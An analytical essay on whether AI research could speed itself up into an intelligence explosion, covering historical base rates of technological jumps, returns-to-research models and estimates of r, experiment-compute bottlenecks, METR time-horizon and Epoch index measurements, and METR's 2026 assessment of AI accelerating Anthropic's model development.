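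Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies that they had not chosen for their jumps. They extended each exponential trend from various past dates and compared the forecasts with what happened. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. The price of solar panels fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013, including a fairly steady decline of about 10 percent a year from 1980. This is good evidence that even huge improvements can be gradual. But Farmer and Lafond studied only costs, and nuclear weapons might not have looked like a jump by that measure.

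Hindsight also makes history look smoother. The size of British warships roughly followed a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and relative to that curve it shows no jumps. But a trend that researchers identify a century later can't help people prepare at the time, and somebody living in 1850 had little reason to trust such a curve. It soon failed. By many measures, about forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the Great Eastern.

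The base rate is also hard to apply to a field that moves as fast as AI. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a jump of 100 years' progress at once would multiply it by 10¹⁰⁰, which is physically impossible. Even an extremely dangerous advance would therefore not count as a large jump.

### Which past events AI resembles

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI differs from earlier technologies, such as ships and bridges, because it will be able to do research. Total research effort currently grows by less than 5 percent a year, but the paper estimates that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. Once AI's labour roughly equals humanity's, total effort should grow much faster, and the paper expects a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. If this is right, AI is comparable to farming and the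 industrial revolution, which changed the pace of progress in almost everything.

That comparison supports the fast continuous view more than the discontinuity view, because farming and industry transformed the world but spread over generations. Two events in about 10,000 years give a rate of 0.2 percent a decade, which doesn't help predict what would happen once AI was already doing most research.

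Recent centuries may not be a normal period for comparison either. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) raises the possibility that their exponential growth was an anomaly, and that progress will level off as bottlenecks multiply and innovations become scarce. Most of the jumps AI Impacts found happened after 1800, though this may be partly because records from that period are better.

Some people who expect a jump reject all such comparisons. The power of the first atomic bomb depended on physics, and a survey of ships and buildings would not have helped anyone estimate it. They argue that the power of the first generally intelligent machine will likewise depend on how intelligence works, and that the only precedent is the human species.

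The usual reply is that if jumps are rare in so many different fields, there is probably a common reason, even if nobody has identified it. That reason should apply to AI too, unless AI comes to depend on something as new as nuclear energy was in 1945. This reply is fairly persuasive while developers mostly improve and enlarge existing kinds of systems. It is less persuasive for a period in which AI does the research, because none of the 38 trends includes anything like that.

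### What a base rate can do

A base rate is a starting estimate, made before considering what is special about AI. Suppose someone gives a large jump a 5 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 19, and then learns something that is four times as likely if a jump is coming as if one is not. The odds become 4 to 19, or about 17 percent. The starting estimate still matters, because the same evidence would raise a 50 percent estimate to 80 percent.

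Strong evidence can outweigh a starting estimate based on past cases. In 2021, Davidson made a forecast from reference classes alone, deliberately ignoring how AI was being developed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that the forecast gave an 8 percent chance that, by 2036, software could do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. His later, more detailed model gives a date of about 2030 once its inputs are corrected.

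A base rate for jumps also does not measure how much damage a jump would do. Rare jumps could still account for most of the expected harm if people were much less able to survive a jump than to survive gradual development.

Better historical research could narrow the disagreement. The most useful step would be to choose trends at random, before anyone had seen the graphs, and to decide in advance how to extrapolate them. Researchers could also collect forecasts made before each jump to find out how often specialists predicted it.

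Grace asks whether jumps are less common when more people work directly on improving a metric, and whether they come more often from new insights than from steady effort. The rate of jumps in AI should be lower than average if heavy investment prevents them, but could be higher if insights cause them even in crowded fields. AI Impacts would take the case for a jump in AI more seriously if simple inventions often caused jumps, or if valuable technologies tended to be very powerful from the start. It would also reconsider if quantitative models showed that AI's feedback loop was unusually fast and persistent, but that requires evidence about AI research itself.

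## Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up

Recursive self-improvement speeds up progress, but progress also slows as researchers use up the easiest discoveries. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the balance between these effects in ordinary innovation, and several researchers have applied it to AI.

### When growth accelerates

Let A stand for the level of AI software, measured by efficiency, so that when A doubles, the same computers can do twice as much AI work of a given quality. Let R stand for research effort. The speed at which software improves is then

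dA/dt = R^a × A^(1−b)

The exponent a measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is normally below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With a = 0.6, for example, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, R^a/A^b. If a fixed number of people do all the research, R stays the same and the growth rate falls as A rises. With b = 0.5 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, the next two doublings take about 17 and 24 months. Companies can keep the original pace only by hiring more and more researchers.

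Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When A doubles, those computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(a−b). This rate rises as software improves if a is greater than b, or equivalently if the returns to research, r = a/b, are greater than 1. If r equals 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth gradually slows. In Ord's equation, dA/dt = kA^p, the exponent p equals 1 + a − b.

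Researchers can estimate r from the period when people did the research. If effort grows at a steady rate, software eventually settles into steady growth, and R^a/A^b stays constant. That requires b times the growth rate of A to equal a times the growth rate of R, so r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. It is also the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Doubling total effort makes software 2.3 times as efficient if r = 1.2, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort, but only 1.6 times as efficient if r = 0.7, which is not enough.

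### How fast an acceleration would be

The table uses b = 0.5 and a first doubling time of 12 months. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(a−b), which is about 1.07 when r is 1.2.

| r | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 12, 13.3, 14.8 | 16.7 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 11.2, 10.4 | 7.5 years |
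| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 3.3 years |

So r above 1 does not by itself mean an explosion within months. With r = 1.2, the formula reaches infinity only after about 15 years, and the second doubling is only about 24 days shorter than the first, a difference an observer could easily miss. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly concludes from its own model that AI development can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, and that it can also be very fast without being self-amplifying.

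The starting speed matters as much as r. In the table, software is still doubling once a year when AI takes over the research, but the takeover could increase research effort enormously. If effort rose a hundredfold at once and a were 0.6, progress would become about 16 times as fast, and the first doubling would take 23 days. With r = 1.2, software would then improve a thousandfold in less than six months. With r = 0.7, and therefore a = 0.35, progress would become only five times as fast and then steadily slow down, but software would still improve a thousandfold in about 40 months. The economics blogger Noah Smith has come to doubt that the AI safety debate should centre on whether there will be an intelligence explosion (Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*), and this second case is a good reason to share his doubt.

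The equation also treats every improvement as immediately useful for further research. In practice, a company may have to train a new model first, so Ord's point about the minimum length of each round applies. With r = 2, the sixth doubling in the table would take about two months, so it would fall behind schedule if training a successor took three. To find out when this limit would apply, companies would have to measure how long a discovery takes to reach the AI systems that do their research, and whether that delay is shrinking.

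### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought that r is plausibly above 1. Tadepalli compares their range with his own estimate and with others by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in various domains | none given | 1 to 4 |
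| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it.

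Tadepalli's calculation shows why the answer is so uncertain. He estimates that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the research staff of leading AI companies grows by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the logarithms of these figures is 0.92/0.86, or about 1.07.

The figure for efficiency pools four estimates that differ widely. The highest is based on the computing power that openly available models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After allowing for better hardware, that requirement fell about 3.2-fold a year, which on its own would make r about 1.4. The lowest comes from researchers who retrained old types of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on how much computing power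 is used. The remaining gain was about 2.6-fold over 11 years, which would make r about 0.1.

The choice between these two figures depends partly on what "efficiency" should cover. If most improvements help only when companies also use more computing power, past progress overstates what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of computers. That would be a serious problem for most estimates of r, because they use data from years when computing power was growing rapidly.

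Prices suggest faster progress. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok quotes a report by the research group Epoch AI, which found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year over three years. If better software explained the whole decline, r would be about 3. But prices also fall when chips improve or companies accept smaller profits, so this figure is too high for software alone.

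*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on one training benchmark, better algorithms cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. That is about 2.5-fold a year, almost exactly Tadepalli's pooled figure. However, GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and efficiency may be improving at a different rate in the largest models.

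The estimates of effort are uncertain too. Tadepalli counts staff, but AI companies have also given each researcher more computing power. If this has made total research effort grow faster than the number of researchers, the true r is lower than estimated.

To test how much each uncertainty matters, Tadepalli ran his model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Progress became self-sustaining in 49 percent of the runs, which he stresses is not the probability that it will happen. Progress never became self-sustaining in the fifth of runs with the slowest growth in efficiency, but it did in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing how quickly efficiency is improving would remove 45 percent of the model's uncertainty about whether progress sustains itself, more than knowing all the other inputs together. The most useful measurement would therefore compare the computing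 power that each company's newest and earlier models need for a fixed set of tasks.

### Diminishing returns

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI could improve itself explosively. He considers the hypothesis so extraordinary that it needs very strong evidence. Good ideas become harder to find, one bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process, and physical limits eventually apply. Intelligence also grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

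Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. Drug companies produced more than 40 approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. He argues that better researchers would not remove the problem, because the remaining discoveries are themselves harder to make.

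This is a good argument against assuming that progress will accelerate, but r already allows for it through the exponent b, which reflects that ideas become harder to find. It is still unknown whether AI adds research effort faster than that difficulty grows.

One of Thorstad's own examples shows that falling research productivity is compatible with an r well above 1. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell 18-fold, so companies needed 18 times as much effort to maintain that pace. Effort therefore doubled a little over four times while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, which implies an r of about 5. If better chips had automatically supplied proportionally more chip research, the industry would have accelerated despite its diminishing returns. This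 calculation does not show that r is anywhere near 5 for AI software.

Thorstad makes a stronger argument when he questions how long high returns would last. The philosopher David Chalmers has defended the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As support, he points out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that intelligence and design ability differ, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

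Estimates of r have a similar weakness to Chalmers's example, because they describe a few past years and r could fall later. Cunningham and colleagues accept that acceleration may sustain itself for a while and then stop. Even so, a few years of acceleration could transform AI. If r stayed at 2 for ten doublings and then dropped to 0.5, software would improve a thousandfold in 3.3 years before the slowdown began. Researchers would need to estimate r repeatedly, using the same method, to see whether it is falling and how quickly.

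Thorstad's argument about physical limits mostly concerns hardware. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so hardware is unlikely to improve explosively. These limits matter less if AI research speeds itself up by improving software that runs on existing computers. Software must have limits too, but nobody knows how far away they are.

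On his last point, Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil-reservoir modelling. In each field, people applied exponentially more computing power over time, while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors in the best chips rose 33-million-fold in 50 years, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

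But whether progress counts as linear depends on the scale. The survey measures chess and Go performance in Elo ratings, where every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so linear gains in Elo are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Intelligence has no natural unit by which to decide which description is right.

The equation avoids this problem by counting how much AI work the computers can do, without assigning that work a level of intelligence. But this is valid only if more work can make up for less talent. Tadepalli objects that some number of first-year computer-science students could then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If more work can't make up for less talent, efficiency could keep accelerating while research ran into problems that no number of AI systems of the same quality could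 solve. An experiment could test this by giving a large group of weaker AI systems and a small group of stronger ones the same computing budget and the same open research problem.

### Tasks that resist automation

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2019 that rapid progress in most tasks cannot sustain explosive growth if some essential tasks lag behind. Thorstad applies their reasoning to AI: if a tenth of a process cannot become faster, the whole can become at most ten times as fast.

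The tenfold limit assumes that research needs every task in fixed proportions. If doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another, the limit is higher. For example, researchers who have trouble choosing the best idea could test more ideas. If people work only on the tenth of tasks that AI cannot do, the limit is about 370 times the original research output under the degree of substitution that Tadepalli assumes.

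The limit also rises as AI learns to do more tasks. Tadepalli therefore replaces the single condition r > 1 with two. AI must become more efficient quickly enough at the tasks it can already do, and the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink quickly enough. If AI gained new abilities without becoming more efficient, a fixed stock of computers would have to cover more tasks.

For the second condition, he uses METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes successfully half the time. He assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. He calculates from the task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. On his central estimate, each doubling of total research raises the limit set by human tasks about 11-fold, when a twofold rise would be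 enough.

This makes efficiency the more likely obstacle, and it was the obstacle in 80 percent of his runs. It also means that learning exactly how fast time horizons are growing would remove almost none of the uncertainty in his model, even though their growth is one of the most closely watched measures of AI progress.

The argument's weak point is its assumption about length. A task may resist automation because it requires judgement that nobody knows how to test, or because a company insists that a person make the decision, and some such tasks are very short. If a few of them remain unautomated as time horizons grow, the human share will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli calculates, and Aghion and his co-authors' argument will fully apply.

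Direct records of research work would be better evidence than time horizons. Anthropic has divided its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. It has published only aggregate figures, so outsiders would need the ratings for individual tasks over several years to see whether the remaining human work is shrinking steadily or has levelled off at tasks that are hard to automate.

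### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers learn largely by training models and seeing what happens, which takes computing power. An AI company could automate all its researchers and still have to wait for experiments to run. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies often use a large part of their computing power for experiments. Tadepalli's model leaves experiments out, so if they are a serious constraint, self-sustaining progress is less likely than his results suggest.

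How much the constraint matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test, more AI researchers add nothing once all the computers are busy. R then stops growing, and successive doublings of software take 12, 17 and 24 months, as they did with a fixed number of human researchers.

Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally, with research effort proportional to the square root of each. When A doubles, the amount of thinking doubles but the computing power for experiments stays the same, so R rises only 1.4-fold. The condition for acceleration becomes r > 2, which none of the central estimates in the table meets. If thinking can easily replace experiments, the condition stays close to r > 1.

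People who expect an explosion can reasonably reply that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need. If a model of a given quality takes half as much computing power to train, the same computers can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. AI researchers might also choose their experiments better, or stop unpromising ones sooner.

But small experiments that need less computing power help only if their results carry over to large models. If researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the newest systems, the number of useful experiments depends on the raw amount of computing power, which better software does not increase. The finding that most past gains depended on scale makes this worry more serious, since an experiment on a small model might miss such a gain.

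Existing data do not resolve the dispute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute research labour for computing power. According to Tadepalli, their results range from fixed proportions to easy substitution, which covers nearly the whole disagreement.

An AI company could learn much more by experimenting on its own research. It could give similar teams different amounts of computing power, let them use as much AI labour as they wanted, and compare how much each team improved a model. It could also check how often improvements found in small models also work in large ones. If a team with a tenth of the computing power did nearly as well, and its discoveries worked in large models, the need to run experiments would only weakly limit the pace of research.

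Companies can also buy more computers. Cunningham and colleagues include a wider loop in which better AI increases economic output, which then pays for more computing power and data. This could relieve the constraint over several years, but it would do little to sustain an explosion that was supposed to take months, because chip factories, power stations and data centres take longer than that to build. Tadepalli holds the number of computers fixed for this reason.

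### Measuring success, and improving data

Someone could accept all this mathematics and still doubt that AI can tell good research from bad. AI systems learn best when a computer can check the answer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, discusses this objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). One critic, Cindy Wu, told him that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can pursue without gaming them, and producing the data this requires.

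Patel answers that AI research already has good measures. The first stage of training teaches a model to predict text, and developers can test how well it predicts text it has never seen. They could also time how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or count how many open mathematical problems it solves. He argues that a real advance in learning methods will show up on many such measures, because these methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer to translate languages, and it turned out to work for images too.

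Patel describes a study he and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, carried out with public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples. Patel concludes that people who know only machine learning can improve the data, so an AI system that is good at machine learning could do so too.

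This answer is persuasive for the first stage of training. It is less so for later stages, in which models learn to do whole jobs, because public text collections contain little evidence about the data used in those stages. Filtering also has diminishing returns. Tadepalli cites removing duplicated text as one easy gain that researchers can make only once.

Cunningham and colleagues raise the related possibility that AI might become much better at optimising measurable parts of AI research while improving more slowly at other valuable work. Research could then speed up without producing the general ability that Patel predicts. To tell these outcomes apart, developers could test the improvements that AI systems find by optimising one measure on tasks that the systems weren't optimising for and their designers hadn't considered.

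Patel's forecast also requires more than r > 1. He expects AI researchers to make as much progress in one year as was made from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, progress would take more than 12 years to become six times as fast with r = 1.2, and nearly three years with r = 2. His timetable therefore requires either a very high r or a large increase in research effort when AI takes over the work, and that increase would be difficult if computing power for experiments were scarce.

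### How strong the loop is now

The estimates of r describe what would happen if AI did the research. People still do much of it, so the current feedback loop could be too weak to sustain itself even if a fully automated one would be strong enough.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's current strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. In their model, progress sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since companies introduced coding agents. At that rate, a ten-point improvement would make research about 2.4 times as productive, but self-sustaining progress would require about four times. They conclude that AI progress is probably not self-sustaining yet, but that the loop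 has recently been getting stronger.

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to become roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 9 and 15 percent imply that about 1.7 times would be enough. Naam's chart of the loop's strength cites Cunningham and colleagues' model, so this threefold to sixfold gap shows how much the model's result depends on the numbers people put into it.

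Naam also argues that AI's impressive results come with sharply diminishing returns. Companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace, he says, and may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration in September 2026, though METR has since estimated that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

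The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also discussed the rising amount of research needed per unit of progress in November 2026. As the history of computer chips shows, this rise alone does not determine whether progress slows. Suppose each point on a capability index takes 12 percent more research than the last. If each point makes AI researchers 9 percent more productive, progress slows unless companies spend more. If it makes them 15 percent more productive, progress accelerates even though each point still takes more research than the last. Neither figure is informative without the other, so companies would have to report both for the same period.

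The 9 percent figure is especially uncertain because an engineer who writes code twice as fast may not make discoveries twice as fast. In a research note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop. They describe their calibration as a very loose first draft. They also find no overwhelming evidence that any of the known bottlenecks would stop an acceleration, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid one.

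AI companies already have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They also ask what share of technical advances AI produces. These figures would narrow the range of plausible answers, but a company could more directly measure the most uncertain link, the effect of better AI models on research progress. It could withhold its newest model from a random selection of research projects for several months and compare how much each project improved the company's software.

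## What measurements of AI progress show

In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was the main reason. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI has begun to speed up its own progress. The evidence is hard to interpret, partly because Anthropic kept much of the data secret and partly because AI ability has no natural unit.

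### Hours of human work and points on an index

METR's best-known scale is the time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks and, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, runs each model about eight times on every task. It then fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 percent chance of success.

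A horizon of 27 hours therefore describes how hard the tasks are for people. The AI system may finish them much faster, but it still fails half of them. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, because cutting the length to a quarter raises the odds from even to four to one. A model with a 27-hour horizon could then complete tasks of just under seven hours with 80 percent reliability.

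*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of work. As Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, it merges 37 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI gives every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and looks for the values that best fit the formula

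score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

With a = 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. A model 20 points better scores 88 percent, and one 40 points better scores 98 percent. A benchmark can therefore distinguish only between models whose capability is near its difficulty, so Epoch AI needs harder benchmarks as models improve. The method can compare two models even if they were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models were run on both.

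Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score on the index had risen about 14 points a year for two years. *The Epoch Brief* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, beating the previous record by five points. The score was above the trend, but the five-point gain equals only about four months of progress at the earlier rate, whereas AI Impacts counts a jump only when it equals ten years of progress.

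### The same data, straight or bent

Whether progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose an AI system has to get every step of a task right, and developers reduce its errors by the same amount each year.

| Year | Errors per 100 steps | Longest task it completes half the time | Growth in task length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 69 steps | |
| 1 | 0.75 | 92 steps | 33% |
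| 2 | 0.5 | 138 steps | 50% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 277 steps | 100% |

The error rate falls in a straight line, while the time horizon follows a hyperbola that goes to infinity in year four, even though the developers' work has not sped up. Both columns are accurate, but someone who saw only one could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

METR's scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are almost as easy for AI as tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth up to early 2025 may have been easier for this reason, but the growth since then can't have been, because the best models had already passed the easy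 range.

Smoothly stretching the scale can create or remove a gradual curve in a trend, but not a sharp bend or a jump. If the slope doubles on a particular day, stretching the scale changes the slope just before and just after that day by the same factor, so it still doubles. With a few dozen noisy data points, however, it is often hard to tell a gradual curve from a sharp bend.

The estimated growth rate also depends on the start date of the data. METR's old estimate, based on data from 2019 onwards, was that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, which is equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months. Starting from 27 hours, the slower trend would reach 89 hours after a year (a little over two working weeks), and the faster one would reach about 270 hours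 (nearly seven working weeks). The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but it had not slowed by November 2026.

The time horizon estimated for any single model is much less certain than the trend across models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of treating the data on how long tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that a plausible systematic error in those data could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in March 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom,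 or 13 months of progress at the pace METR reported in November, so a jump equal to half a year of progress could easily have gone unnoticed.

Researchers had already argued about how scoring affects the shape of a trend. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks that small language models could barely do but models above a certain size suddenly did well. Some people took this as a sign that dangerous abilities might appear without warning. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that more than 92 percent of the examples in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both of which gave no credit for a near miss. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the improvement looked smooth. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly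 by scoring them more harshly.

This removed much of the evidence for sudden gains. The practical lesson was that developers should track partial success as well as complete success, because partial success starts to rise earlier.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares how well straight, broken and curved trend lines fit four measures of AI capability, including Epoch's own index, and finds acceleration on three. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, shows no acceleration, though it has only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models. So the acceleration is probably real, but it may be limited to the kinds of work that companies can most easily train AI for.

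### Inside Anthropic

A small METR team, equivalent to two or three full-time employees, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment.

Anthropic's main public figure comes from AECI, its internal version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier rate, Anthropic's progress in one year would have taken about two. By AI Impacts' method, that is one year more progress than expected, spread over several steps.

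Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from that error.

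The apparent pattern of progress also depends heavily on whether unreleased models count. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could show an unchanged rate of progress with a single step up at Claude Mythos, a family of larger models. The internal models rule that out, because scores kept climbing quickly after the step. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a step at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. The public could therefore have seen a sudden jump while Anthropic's staff saw an increase in the rate of progress, or there could have been some of each.

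METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors contributed more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80 percent of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. People still do the most important work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training by itself, though researchers at the company described "signs of life".

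Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on compute, and better algorithms also depend on experiments. On Genewein and colleagues' figures, training compute grows 3.75-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If compute keeps growing at that rate and overall progress becomes 1.7 times as fast, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally to that improvement, researchers have to be more than six times as productive (2.5 squared). Cotra also allows for ideas becoming harder to find and estimates that researchers would have to be roughly ten times as productive, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

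The conclusion is very sensitive to the first number. If we use METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers and attribute 80 percent of the increase to AI, the speed-up is about 1.3. By the same arithmetic, a speed-up of that size would require researchers' productivity to rise by a factor of less than three.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts, made less than three months earlier, had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November. These forecasters all now expect that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) makes a smaller change to his view of what happens after that. He thinks the result counts against the extreme claim that extra research labour barely helps unless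 computing power also grows faster. It does not test the more moderate claim that a shortage of computing power would cap the acceleration at several times today's pace. He thinks an intelligence explosion "could still go either way".

Outsiders cannot check the most important steps. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including, as Cotra notes, its reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could accelerate other developers. The redacted evidence may not strengthen the case, since METR also writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to put it together. The published figures deserve some extra weight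 because METR saw more evidence than it could publish, but the 80 percent remains a guess.

### Research without an answer key

The AECI figures mostly concern well-specified tasks. Whether AI can sustain its own progress depends more on how well it can do open-ended research, which requires deciding what to try and judging whether the results are meaningful.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates one part of that work: designing and interpreting experiments. The model under test only describes an experiment in words. A fixed coding agent then writes the program, runs it on a single chip and reports the outcome, so the model's coding skill makes little difference. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or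 Google DeepMind, to attempt the tasks under the same conditions. They used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95 percent interval: 1.15 to 4.37), reaching the same score with less than half the computing time. An average attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as a human's.

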